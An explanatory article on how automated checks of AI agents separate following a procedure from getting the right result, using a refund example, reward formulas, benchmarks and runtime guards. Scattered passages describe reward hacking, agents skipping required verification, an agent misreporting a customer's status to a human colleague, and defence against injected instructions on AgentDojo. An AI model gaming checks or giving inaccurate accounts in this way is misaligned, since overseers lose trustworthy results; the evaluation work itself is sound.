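# Procedural compliance versus substantive correctness in automated checks of AI agents

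## What agent checks examine and how they can disagree

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. A tool call is a structured message that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the agent's environment when the run ends. If an agent finishes by telling a customer that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the trace, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

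Developers usually run agents too often to read every trace, so they rely on automated checks. Some checks are a few lines of code that compare a recorded value with an expected one. Others are LLM judges, language models that grade another model's output or trace. An LLM judge can grade free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Developers use the same checks to score benchmarks, to block an agent's actions while it works, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce high-scoring runs more often. This training does not discourage errors that the check misses.

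Many of these checks are procedural. They test form, order or protocol, so a run can pass them whatever its result. A substantive check tests whether the result is true or whether the intended outcome happened. A run can pass a procedural check and fail a substantive one, or the reverse, and a customer refund can illustrate both cases.

### One refund, handled four ways

Suppose a shop's agent must take five steps for each valid refund request: verify the customer's identity, look up the order, check eligibility, pay, and confirm the payment to the customer. A customer returns headphones that cost $80. She has opened the box, so the shop charges an $8 restocking fee and the correct refund is $72. The eligibility tool gives that figure to any agent that calls it.

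*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a similar simulated support desk, with seven tools and a written operating procedure. The payment tool refunds an order whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as Mohammadi expects a real payments interface would. The software doesn't stop the agent from skipping steps in the procedure, and only a check of the trace reveals that it did.

In the clean run, the agent takes the five steps in order, pays $72 and tells the customer so.

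The overpaying run is compliant but wrong. The agent also takes all five steps in order, but it ignores the $72 figure the eligibility tool returns, pays the full $80 order total and confirms $80.

In the shortcut run, the agent verifies the customer's identity and looks up the order. It then works out the fee from its own instructions and pays her $72. The run is correct because the customer gets exactly what the shop owes her, but it is non-compliant because the agent never called the eligibility tool.

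In the careless run, the agent pays $80 based on the customer's word alone, looks up the order afterwards, and promises a $10 voucher that doesn't appear in any tool result. It never verifies her identity or checks eligibility.

Checks differ in what they read, and five common kinds give these verdicts:

| Run | Procedure followed | Result right | Format | Ordering | Protocol | Grounding | Outcome |
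|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Overpaying | yes | no | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Shortcut | no | yes | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Careless | no | no | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |

### What each check can detect

A format check tests whether the call parses, meaning that the tool exists, the arguments are present and the amount is a number. All four runs pass, because $80 and $72 are both numbers. Format checks are still useful for removing broken runs with little compute. *HyperTool* (2026), which presents a method for agents that use tools, first discards candidate training runs with malformed syntax, missing tool calls or unresolved errors, then has an LLM judge examine whether the tool results in the remaining runs support the answer.

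An ordering check compares positions in the trace. It catches the careless run, where payment came before the lookup. Whether it catches the shortcut run depends on the rule's wording. Under the rule "If both steps occur, eligibility comes before payment", the shortcut run gets a vacuous pass, because the eligibility check never occurred and so the rule didn't apply. The table is based on this weaker wording. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agent traces, avoids such vacuous passes by defining "before" as false when either tool is missing.

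A protocol check tests whether the agent took every required step, and sometimes whether it avoided forbidden ones. The shortcut run fails this check. The overpaying run passes, because the check covers only whether a payment was made, not the amount. A protocol check also needs the right list of steps for the case, since an order outside the return window calls for a refusal or an escalation, not a payment. The central criticism of trace-reading judges in *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is that a trace of the agent's actions does not show which obligations applied to the request, so the judge has to guess them from the same behaviour it is grading.

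Stricter rules can catch more failures but also flag more runs by a working agent. Mohammadi's rule checker missed all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy, because none of its eight rules required the full sequence of tools. Mohammadi later wrote a sequence rule that caught all 50. It also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a working agent that had passed the original rules, which cover amounts and identity as well as the order of steps.

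A grounding check compares what the agent states with what its tools returned. The careless agent's voucher fails this check, but the overpaying agent's $80 passes because that amount appears in the order record.

An outcome check compares the final state or final answer with the correct one. Of the five checks, only this one catches the overpaying run, but it passes the shortcut run. Someone has to establish the correct result beforehand and can get it wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

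An outcome check can also be too loose. Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative set of graders for a refund task. The database check requires a refund with the status "processed". The tool-call check requires identity verification, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. The overpaying run would pass both checks, and so would the shortcut run, because neither check covers eligibility. The LLM judge might still catch the overpayment, because it has to confirm that the reply is based on the retrieved policy. A check of the final state can therefore miss errors in database fields it doesn't read.

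LLM judges can perform most of these checks, within the limits of what the developer shows them. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted one error into each. For four of the six error types, including the skipped eligibility check and the unauthorised amount, the final reply stayed identical to the letter. A judge that receives only the request and the reply then has the same text in front of it for the sound run and the faulty one, and no amount of intelligence will separate them. (The wrong-amount case is somewhat artificial. Mohammadi's inserted errors left the authorised figure in the reply, whereas a working agent stated the sum it had really paid in 20 out of 20 refund replies.)

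Some benchmarks run several checks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in enterprise software, has separate graders for the action taken, its arguments, the ordering, the final state, forbidden actions and the wording of the reply. Out of 555 tasks, 529 have a recorded verdict on the action, 180 on the final state and 164 on ordering, so the checks behind the overall score differ from task to task.

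### Where the line blurs

The table lists "procedure followed" and "result right" as separate facts, and for some steps they are. Without the eligibility check, $72 still reaches the right person, because the check was a way to find the amount and the shortcut agent found it another way.

Consent is different because an agent that cancels a booking without the customer's agreement has produced a wrong result, even if the database looks correct afterwards. Legally required notices work similarly. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of regulated customer service, describes two agents that file the same dispute over an unauthorised bank transaction. US Regulation E requires a bank that wants written confirmation of an orally reported error to tell the customer so and give the address for sending it. Only one agent does this, so the other agent's customer lacks information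 that the law entitles her to. *CXBench* therefore gives each run an outcome verdict and a process verdict, and counts it as a success only if it passes both.

Identity verification falls somewhere between the two. An agent that pays an unverified caller who happens to be the real customer does no damage on that occasion, but it will pay the next impostor in the same way. A check that looks at one result at a time can't detect this problem. A required step often protects against cases other than the one in front of the agent, which is probably the best general reason to keep procedural checks even where an outcome check exists. Elkoussy and Perez take a firmer position for safety-critical work. In their example of clinical triage, they count an agent's work as incorrect if it skips a mandatory check for contraindications, even if its final advice is sound.

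Another reason grounding is hard to place is that the check is formal, comparing the text of an answer with the text of tool results, but its purpose is to catch invention, which is a matter of truth. Elkoussy and Perez's version requires every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool output. An answer can meet that requirement and still give the wrong number from the right record, as the overpaying agent's did. A refusal also meets it, because it contains nothing to verify. And if the order database lists the wrong price, an answer that repeats it is grounded but false.

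Authors also draw the boundary in different places. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) counts truthful statements as part of procedure. It tests whether the agent reported tool data accurately, described the policy correctly, and claimed only the actions it had taken. In one of its airline cases, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent retrieved her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then passed her to a human colleague with a summary that called her Gold. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because it checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. The paper calls this a corrupt success, meaning a run that a benchmark counts as a success although the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user.

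Most people would call that summary a wrong result, because the human colleague may well hand out compensation based on it. Procedural violations, as Cao and colleagues define them, include false statements as well as skipped steps, so a count of them covers more than formalities.

### Older relatives

Businesses compared records of work with prescribed procedures well before language-model agents existed. In process mining, the study of business processes through their computer logs, this is called conformance checking. It measures how closely a log of what happened matches a model of how the process should run. Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, use the example of an insurer that must consult an expert on every high-value claim. In one of their example logs, comparison with the model reveals that the consultation is missing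 for 51 of 252 high-value claims. The method uses only the name of each logged activity and the case it belongs to, so it cannot show whether the insurer paid the right amount.

Rozinat and van der Aalst also pointed out that it is easy to draw a process model that permits any activity in any order. Every log fits such a model perfectly, so the perfect score is uninformative. They added a second measure, appropriateness, partly to penalise models that allow too much.

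*DECLARE* (Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, 2007) presents a workflow system in which the designer states constraints and any behavior that satisfies them is allowed. The constraints are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. The "response" template, □(A → ◇B), requires that whenever A happens, B eventually follows. At the refund desk, A might be the payment and B the confirmation.

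In their main example, one rule requires a hotel to charge any guest who checks out. A guest who leaves without checking out never triggers the rule, so every constraint holds even though the hotel gets no money. This is another vacuous pass. Pesic and colleagues regarded the problem as undesired but unavoidable. Elkoussy and Perez say they modeled their language directly on DECLARE.

An early related check for language models is IFEval, a 2023 benchmark that Singh and colleagues describe as focusing on verifiable instruction constraints. A response can satisfy such constraints and still contain false claims.

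### The false pass rate

How far to trust a check depends on how often the runs it passes turn out to be wrong. The false pass rate is the number of passed runs with a wrong result, divided by the number of passed runs. Suppose the refund desk handles 1,000 requests, and an auditor later establishes the right result for every one of them. The counts are invented:

| | Result right | Result wrong | Total |
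|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure followed | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Procedure not followed | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The protocol check passes 800 runs, of which 80 are wrong, so its false pass rate is 10 percent. That is only slightly below the desk's overall error rate of 13 percent. The check also rejects 200 runs, and in 150 of those the customer got the right amount. The format check passes all 1,000 runs, so its false pass rate is the same as the overall error rate.

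This figure is different from the share of wrong runs that pass, which for the protocol check is 80 out of 130, or about 62 percent.

The false pass rate also belongs to a particular agent as much as to the check. If a new version of the agent follows the procedure just as often but gets the amount wrong in 200 of the 800 compliant runs, the rate rises to 25 percent, and nobody has touched the check. (Yu and colleagues use the similar-sounding "false-pass" for the reverse situation, a right outcome with a failed process. At this desk, that would be the 150.)

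Measuring the false pass rate on real agents requires a second, independent verdict on the runs that passed. For *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use live tool servers, a human annotator reviewed 975 automatic verdicts and rejected 26 of the 514 passes, or about 5 percent. The annotator would also have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the automatic scorer failed. *DynamicMCPBench* defends this imbalance as deliberate and treats its reported scores as lower bounds on what the agents can do.

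In *XStack* (2026), a benchmark in which agents migrate machine-learning code, an automatic grader checked whether each agent had reached its target, which is nominally a test of outcome. Further judges then looked for incorrect work and cheating, and rejected 56 of the 102 results that the grader had passed (55 percent). That figure is not a pure false pass rate, because it combines wrong results with illegitimate ways of reaching the target.

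## Where procedural checks are used in training, benchmarks and runtime guards

Developers run procedural checks while they train a model, when they benchmark the finished agent, and while the agent serves customers. The refund-desk agent that entered $80 instead of $72 in a payment call is a convenient test case for all of these checks, because its only mistake is one value in one well-formed call.

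### Rewards for tool calls

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response that the model tries out. For tool use, a cheap way to get one is to compare the model's call with a reference call stored in the training data. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add two scores together. The format score is 1 if the response contains the required fields in the required order (thinking first, then a tool call or a reply) and 0 if it doesn't. The correctness score runs from −3 to 3. A single call with three parameters can win five points: one for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each right value. The formula is:

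correctness = 6 × (points won ÷ points available) − 3

Suppose the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a payment method. The overpaying agent picks the right tool, uses the right parameters and gets two of the three values right. It scores four points out of five, which converts to a reward of 1.8. The format point brings the total to 2.8 out of a possible 4.

*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the format is right and the call matches the reference in its tool name and every argument. Any other output, including the $80 refund, gets 0.

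ToolRL's reward is additive, meaning that format and correctness each pay without the other. Tool-N1's is gated, because good format pays nothing unless the call is also correct. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, gate the parts of the call instead. They pay 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 more if the parameter names are also right, and a last 0.3 if every value is right too, with a small separate score for format. These are the payments that the three formulas give for some possible responses:

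| Response | ToolRL | Tool-N1 | MATCH, leaving out format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, good format | 4.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right call, bad format (but still readable) | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Right tool, one wrong value | 2.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong tool, all parameters right | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right tool, all three values wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |

Under ToolRL, an agent that charged the customer $72 would receive the same reward as one that refunded her $80 if the two tools share parameter names. Liu and colleagues designed their gate to prevent this kind of scoring.

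The weights also determine which mistake is penalized more. ToolRL gives a slightly higher reward to a correct but badly formatted call (3.0) than to a wrong but well-formatted one (2.8). Qian and colleagues tried shrinking the correctness score to a range of −1 to 1, which by their formula reverses the order, giving the wrong call 1.6 and the correct one 1.0. After this change, accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, fell from 46.2 to 39.5 percent for the smallest of three models and by less than two points for the other two.

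However, a response's total reward matters less than how it compares with the others in its group, because all three methods use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same request and scores each one relative to the group. Suppose that in a group of four, the size ToolRL uses, three responses get every value wrong and the fourth gets only the amount wrong. After normalisation, the fourth scores about 1.73, the same as a perfect call would have scored in its place. Training therefore pushes the model towards the $80 refund until it happens to produce something better. Under Tool-N1's reward, all four responses earn 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

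Partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from but also rewards near misses, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it helps. When Qian and colleagues rewarded only a complete match of the call, their smallest model's score dropped from 46.2 to 36.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with a larger model, which scored 84.8 percent with the all-or-nothing reward and 82.6 percent when good format and the right tool name each earned a small reward. They attribute the difference to reward hacking, in which a model collects reward by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task.

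Liu and colleagues compared the rewards more directly by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on ToolRL's data with each kind. On API-Bank, another test of tool use, the model scored 66.7 percent with the gated reward, 64.3 with the additive one and 60.5 with the binary one. These scores were obtained without their method for choosing training examples, which raised the gated score further.

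Format requirements can improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues kept the binary reward but stopped requiring the model to write out its reasoning in a set format, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 81.9 percent.

In all of these rewards, "correctness" means agreement with the reference call, regardless of what the tool returns or what happens to the customer afterwards. The references can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from datasets generated by other language models and removed entries that called unlisted tools or failed to parse, which is itself a format check. A well-formed reference with the wrong amount, $80, would pass this check, and the reward would then penalise an agent that correctly refunds $72.

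Even so, training models to match calls seems to teach them something more general. Qian and colleagues gave their trained models a search engine and a set of questions, and scored only the final answers. The smallest model's score rose from 20.8 to 44.0 percent, but the largest, which started at 69.6, gained only 2.4 points.

*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward weights during training. The maximum score for format falls from 3 to 2, while the maximum for correctness rises from 2 to 3. Length is worth at most 1. A response that earns full marks for format and nothing else therefore gets half of the maximum reward at the start of training and a third at the end. The $80 refund still earns about 94 percent of the maximum at the start and 92 percent at the end, assuming its length is ideal and the two amounts count as entirely different.

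Fission-GRPO has a second safeguard, which treats any call short of a perfect match as an error. A separate model writes a realistic error message, and the agent practises recovering from it. At the refund desk, the agent would get no error message, because the payment tool accepts $80.

In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the Shopee LLM Team also uses the additive design at industrial scale, adopting ToolRL's two scores, with the same ranges, for a shopping model in the hundred-billion-parameter class.

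### Benchmarks and developer kits

The Berkeley leaderboard grades many single requests much as these rewards do. Its software parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function from its arguments, and compares each part with a list of acceptable values without running the call. The $80 refund would fail because 80 isn't on the list, and so would a sensible call that the list's author hadn't thought of.

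For multi-turn conversations, the leaderboard executes the calls in simulated systems and compares the resulting state with the state the reference calls produce. A second check tests whether the model made necessary calls that don't change the state, such as lookups. The best 7-billion-parameter model of Qian and colleagues passed 86 percent of the syntax-tree tests and 18 percent of the multi-turn ones. The gap suggests that a high score on single calls is weak evidence of success on whole tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because longer conversations are harder under any grader.

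τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail service desks, leaves the route to the agent. It replays the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the end state with the one the agent left behind, and it also looks for required information in the replies. In its successor, τ²-bench, success requires the right final database and a set of natural-language assertions to hold, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains. Some of its tasks call for a refusal. The right final database is then the untouched one, so an agent that does nothing at all passes that part of the test.

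*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in both benchmarks, like Mohammadi's payment tool, execute calls that the written policy forbids. For example, an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking and see no error. The database comparison is important because it detects that the booking is gone, but it misses skipped steps like the one in the shortcut run.

Developers can test the steps an agent takes with ready-made evaluators that compare its tool calls with a reference list. In LangChain's agentevals package, strict mode requires the same calls in the same order, while unordered mode accepts them in any order. Subset mode passes a run that makes no calls outside the list, and superset mode passes one that makes at least the listed calls. Google's Agent Development Kit offers a similar choice between exact, in-order and any-order matching. Its in-order option allows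 extra calls between the listed ones.

At the refund desk, the shortcut agent, which skipped the eligibility tool, passes in subset mode and fails in the others. An agent that made no calls would also pass in subset mode, which is another vacuous pass. An agent that looked up the order twice fails the strict match but passes the superset one. The overpaying agent fails if the evaluator compares arguments, but agentevals lets developers turn that comparison off so that only the tool names count.

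### Guards that act before the call

A runtime guard has to check an action before it takes effect, whereas a benchmark can wait for the final state. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines guard rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. The rule doesn't check the amount, so a $1,000 transfer to the son would also go through without confirmation.

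Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a guard called FORGE that takes in more of the history. (An earlier version had the name PCAS, short for Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites that version as raising policy compliance from 48 to 93 percent.) FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language of if-then statements. One of their examples denies a protected call when no approval is on record, and the refund desk could use a rule of the same shape:

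`Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not EligibilityChecked(a).`

The rule denies action *a* if *a* is a refund with no eligibility check on record. A person can write such rules directly, or a language model can translate them from the written policy.

When the agent then tries to pay, FORGE holds the call and gathers the relevant facts, including the tool and its arguments, the authenticated identity behind the request, and the earlier messages and tool results that may have influenced the call. A Datalog engine applies the rules to these facts. A denial overrides any permission, and if no rule applies, FORGE uses a default. If FORGE blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try again. The decision typically took less than a millisecond in the τ²-bench tests.

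This rule blocks the shortcut agent's payment until it runs the eligibility check, but it doesn't stop the overpaying agent, which already ran that check. A second rule could catch the $80 by denying any refund whose amount differs from the figure the eligibility tool returned. That would be a substantive check, which is possible because the right answer is already in the trace. FORGE's retail rules come close to this by tracking each order's original payment method across calls. The guard in *Sapien* (2026) permits a call only if the sequence so far plus that call fits the policy. It can also store a value at one step and compare it at a later one.

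Some guards use a solver for the comparison, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) takes this approach. *NOMOS* (2026), which also compiles written policies into gates on tool calls, cites it as earlier work. *MENTOR* (2026) expresses the order of calls in temporal logic and uses the solver for limits on their arguments. A solver can also search for argument values that satisfy every limit, but a permitted value may not be the right one. For example, if the policy caps refunds at $100, both $72 and $80 satisfy it.

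### Where translation goes wrong

A guard enforces the rule as encoded, even if the policy's author meant something else. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model translating a policy may drop a clause, invent a rule, or misstate a condition. They therefore check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the text. The refund rule above could easily contain such an error. If `EligibilityChecked` doesn't require the check to be on the order being refunded, an agent could check one order and refund another.

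Errors can also come from the facts that the rules rely on. Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, which the software has to extract from the conversation. Datalog also treats anything missing from the record as false, so if the log loses an eligibility check, the refund rule blocks a legitimate payment. A missing fact can also let a prohibited action through. One of the published airline rules denies certain cancellations only if the agent has retrieved the reservation. An agent that cancels without retrieving it never triggers that rule, so another rule has to require the lookup.

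*Soteria* (2026), which also turns benchmark policies into formal rules, reports that the encoding took a few hours per benchmark. Its developers corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. An organization that deploys a guard won't have benchmark answers to audit against. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots, the rules had 96 percent precision and 71 percent recall, meaning they seldom raised a false alarm but missed almost three in ten of the hazards.

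*MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to look for conflicts between generated checks and a separate model of how the tools work. If the solver finds a conflict, it returns an example run on which the two disagree. This exposes a misreading only if it affects just one of the two.

Even a faithful rule can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data, FORGE cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. Success on those tasks requires following the airline's policy, so blocking a violation often prevents a failure.

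### Grading the path or the result

Developers disagree about how much to test an agent's steps. Anthropic's guide describes checking for a set sequence of tool calls as a common but mistaken instinct. Agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer didn't foresee, so these tests fail agents that took a valid route. The guide recommends grading what the agent produced instead in most cases. It also recommends partial credit for multi-part tasks, because a support agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit makes a benchmark score more detailed, but in training it would be an additive reward, with the problems described above.

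In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) argue for testing individual steps, because a team that sees an end-to-end score move by a few points can't tell why. A test of one observable action shows the team what broke, and a suite of such tests can run in seconds. In their sample test, an agent is asked about the weather in Mountain View and must call a search tool to pass. An agent that searches and then misreports the temperature would still pass, but without the test, an agent that guessed correctly from memory could seem competent.

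The two guides are closer in practice than this suggests. Mullen and Gunderman advise against requiring rigid tool sequences for complex tasks, where they prefer looser, outcome-based checks. They regard step tests as a complement to end-to-end benchmarks. Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web when it should, such as for the weather. It also included questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, because testing only one side can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

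That warning also applies to the Google engineers' suggestion of letting a language model rewrite its own system prompt until a failing test passes. The other tests are supposed to prevent damage elsewhere. But if none of them checks for needless searches or wrong answers, the model can pass the weather test by adding an instruction to search every time.

Checks that grade results can also be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, where one of the graders enforced a number format and rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95 percent after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

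The case for requiring steps is stronger when grading the result would miss something or come too late. Anthropic's objection has less force when the step itself is an obligation, as with the bank's notice or the contraindication check, because an agent that reaches the same result another way still hasn't met that obligation. Some actions also can't be reversed. A shop can recover or write off an $8 overpayment, but once an agent has emailed confidential files to an outsider, grading the outcome can't undo the disclosure.

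## How often procedure and result disagree in recorded runs

Several groups of researchers have scored recorded runs on both procedure and result. Their percentages describe two different disagreements: compliant but wrong runs, like the $80 refund, which expose a gap in the procedural check, and correct but non-compliant runs, like the $72 refund without an eligibility check, which expose a gap in the outcome check. Most published figures count correct but non-compliant runs, because most of these researchers wanted to know what outcome-only benchmarks miss. Those figures don't measure how often an agent follows the procedure and still gets the wrong result.

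### The answer depends on how strict the procedure test is

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) recorded 15,475 trials in which four models carried out written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods or vetting a new business customer. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server released one step at a time and required a report before it released the next.

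A trial counts as adherent if the model called at least half of the tools expected for that case. The order of the calls, their arguments and the use of the results don't matter. Schabert and Peters report how many trials were adherent and how many were both adherent and correct. The difference is the compliant but wrong share, in percent of all trials:

| Model | Delivery | Adherent | Adherent and correct | Compliant but wrong (approx.) |
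|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | whole procedure | 76 | 61.0 | 15 |
| Ministral 3 8B | step by step | 95 | 67.5 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | whole procedure | 86 | 78.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | step by step | 97 | 79.0 | 18 |
| GLM 5 | whole procedure | 92 | 84.8 | 7 |
| GLM 5 | step by step | 99 | 82.0 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | whole procedure | 95 | 85.5 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | step by step | 99 | 83.8 | 15 |

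Releasing the procedure one step at a time reduced correct answers that bypassed it from between 2.1 and 4.5 percent of trials, depending on the model, to 0.3 percent or less. But the share of trials that followed the procedure and still got a wrong answer rose for all four models. For Ministral, the smallest, about 20 percent of the trials that followed the procedure had a wrong answer when it was delivered all at once, and about 29 percent when it was delivered in steps. The paper describes Ministral's accuracy in such trials as roughly unchanged, which doesn't fit these pooled figures. The most likely explanation for the rise is that some trials that would have skipped steps and failed now completed the steps and failed. Overall accuracy rose by a statistically insignificant 2.3 percentage points for Ministral and fell by between 2.5 and 4.7 points for the other three models.

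Few trials overall were correct but non-compliant. The exception was the vetting of business customers, where the models reached 31 to 49 percent of their correct answers without running the prescribed verification tools. Clearer instructions can make such shortcuts more common. When Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures for DeepSeek V3.2 with explicit thresholds and tool names, its accuracy rose from 61 to 83 percent. The share of its correct answers that bypassed the procedure also rose, from 0.3 to 5.1 percent, because the model could now infer some answers without calling the tools.

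The analysis excludes one further domain, warehouse inspection, because a bug in its barcode tool caused the procedure to produce wrong answers in 41 percent of cases. Agents that avoided the tools did better there.

Yu and colleagues found the opposite balance in regulated customer service. Of 840 runs by seven models, 582 reached the right outcome, but only 116 of those also passed the process check, so 466 were correct but non-compliant. Compliant but wrong runs seem to have been rare. The published process score for gpt-5.4 corresponds to 26 passes in 120 runs, and 25 of those 26 also reached the right outcome, so one run was compliant but wrong.

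Much of this contrast probably arises because the two procedure tests differ in difficulty. Calling half of the expected tools is easy, so many incorrect runs pass that test. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, a single missed disclosure fails the run, so few runs pass, and nearly all of those are correct. The pass rate also depends on which rules are checked. When gpt-5.4 could submit filings itself instead of leaving that to the software, only 0.8 percent of its runs passed both checks. When Yu and colleagues rescored the same runs without the checks on how the filing was submitted, 18.3 percent passed.

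*Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents a tool for finding violations in agent traces, likewise counts a run as non-compliant if it contains one violation. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83 percent) were non-compliant. In 11 instances the agent did a sum in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. One was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct.

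### Seven models on twelve workflows

Elkoussy and Perez avoid a single pass-or-fail verdict on procedure by giving partial credit. Each rule in their language, AgentLTL, is a formula that a trace either satisfies or breaks. For example:

`G(search → F cite)`

This rule is DECLARE's "response" template written with G for "always" and F for "eventually". It requires a citation at some point after every search. The trace "search, cite, search" breaks the rule because no citation follows the second search. Rules can also cover values in the trace, for example by requiring that every number one tool returns is passed to another tool.

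The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfies:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

The rules fall into six layers:

| Layer | What its rules test | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent took the right branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| 2 | Arguments that come straight from the task are right | 1.5 |
| 3 | The whole sequence of calls is in order | 4.0 |
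| 4 | Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3.0 |
| 5 | Each tool has the right number of calls | 3.0 |
| 6 | All arguments are right, including those computed from earlier results | 1.0 |

Suppose the refund desk had one rule in each layer, for a total weight of 14.5. The overpaying agent breaks only the rule in layer 6, because it should have taken the $72 from the eligibility result. It scores 1 − 1/14.5, or 0.93. An agent that looks up the order before verifying the customer, and then refunds the correct $72, breaks the rules in layers 3 and 4. It scores 1 − 7/14.5, or 0.52. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight so that one early arithmetic error wouldn't remove the credit for everything after it. As a result, the score is least sensitive to the kind of error that makes a refund wrong.

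Their benchmark has twelve workflow templates built from loops, branches and lists. The tools do simple arithmetic and have meaningless names such as tool_a, so an agent can't guess the procedure from them. In one template, the agent calls a tool with 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds each even result once and each odd result twice, and stops when the total reaches a target. With a target of 10, the tool returns 2 and then 5, the total goes from 2 to 12, and the answer is 12. A program works out the right answer and a reference trace for each task, which takes between 2 and 50 calls. Each of seven models did 360 runs unaided and another 360 with a guard that blocked rule-breaking calls:

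| Model | Compliance | Accuracy | Compliance with guard | Accuracy with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.989 | 0.896 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.829 | 0.403 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.891 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.961 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.944 | 0.823 | 0.711 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.325 | 0.717 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.556 | 0.867 | 0.786 |

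Without the guard, Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance but the second-lowest accuracy, getting more than half of the tasks wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the second-highest accuracy but the third-lowest compliance.

Qwen3-Next's compliance score of 0.874 averages partial credit, so it isn't the share of runs that were compliant. The rules on the whole sequence of calls allow a rough estimate of how often procedure and result disagree, if each run has one such rule, as the design suggests. Qwen3-Next satisfied 68.6 percent of these rules and answered 43.3 percent of the tasks correctly, so in at least 25 percent of its runs it made all the required calls in order but gave a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied 15.3 percent of the rules and answered 94.4 percent of the tasks correctly, so in at least 79 percent of its runs it gave the right answer without following the required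 sequence.

Calling these tools out of order often does no harm, because they always return the same output for the same input and don't change anything. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models often send calls in a batch when the procedure requires them one at a time. Batching works with these tools, but an agent that issues a refund in the same batch as the identity check risks paying someone who fails the check.

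Runs that follow the procedure but get the wrong answer are concentrated in certain templates. On a template that filters a list and adds up the results, Gemma-4-26B scored 96.5 percent on compliance and 6.7 percent on accuracy. The template has no tool for the final addition, so an agent can make every tool call correctly and then get the sum wrong in a step that no rule covers.

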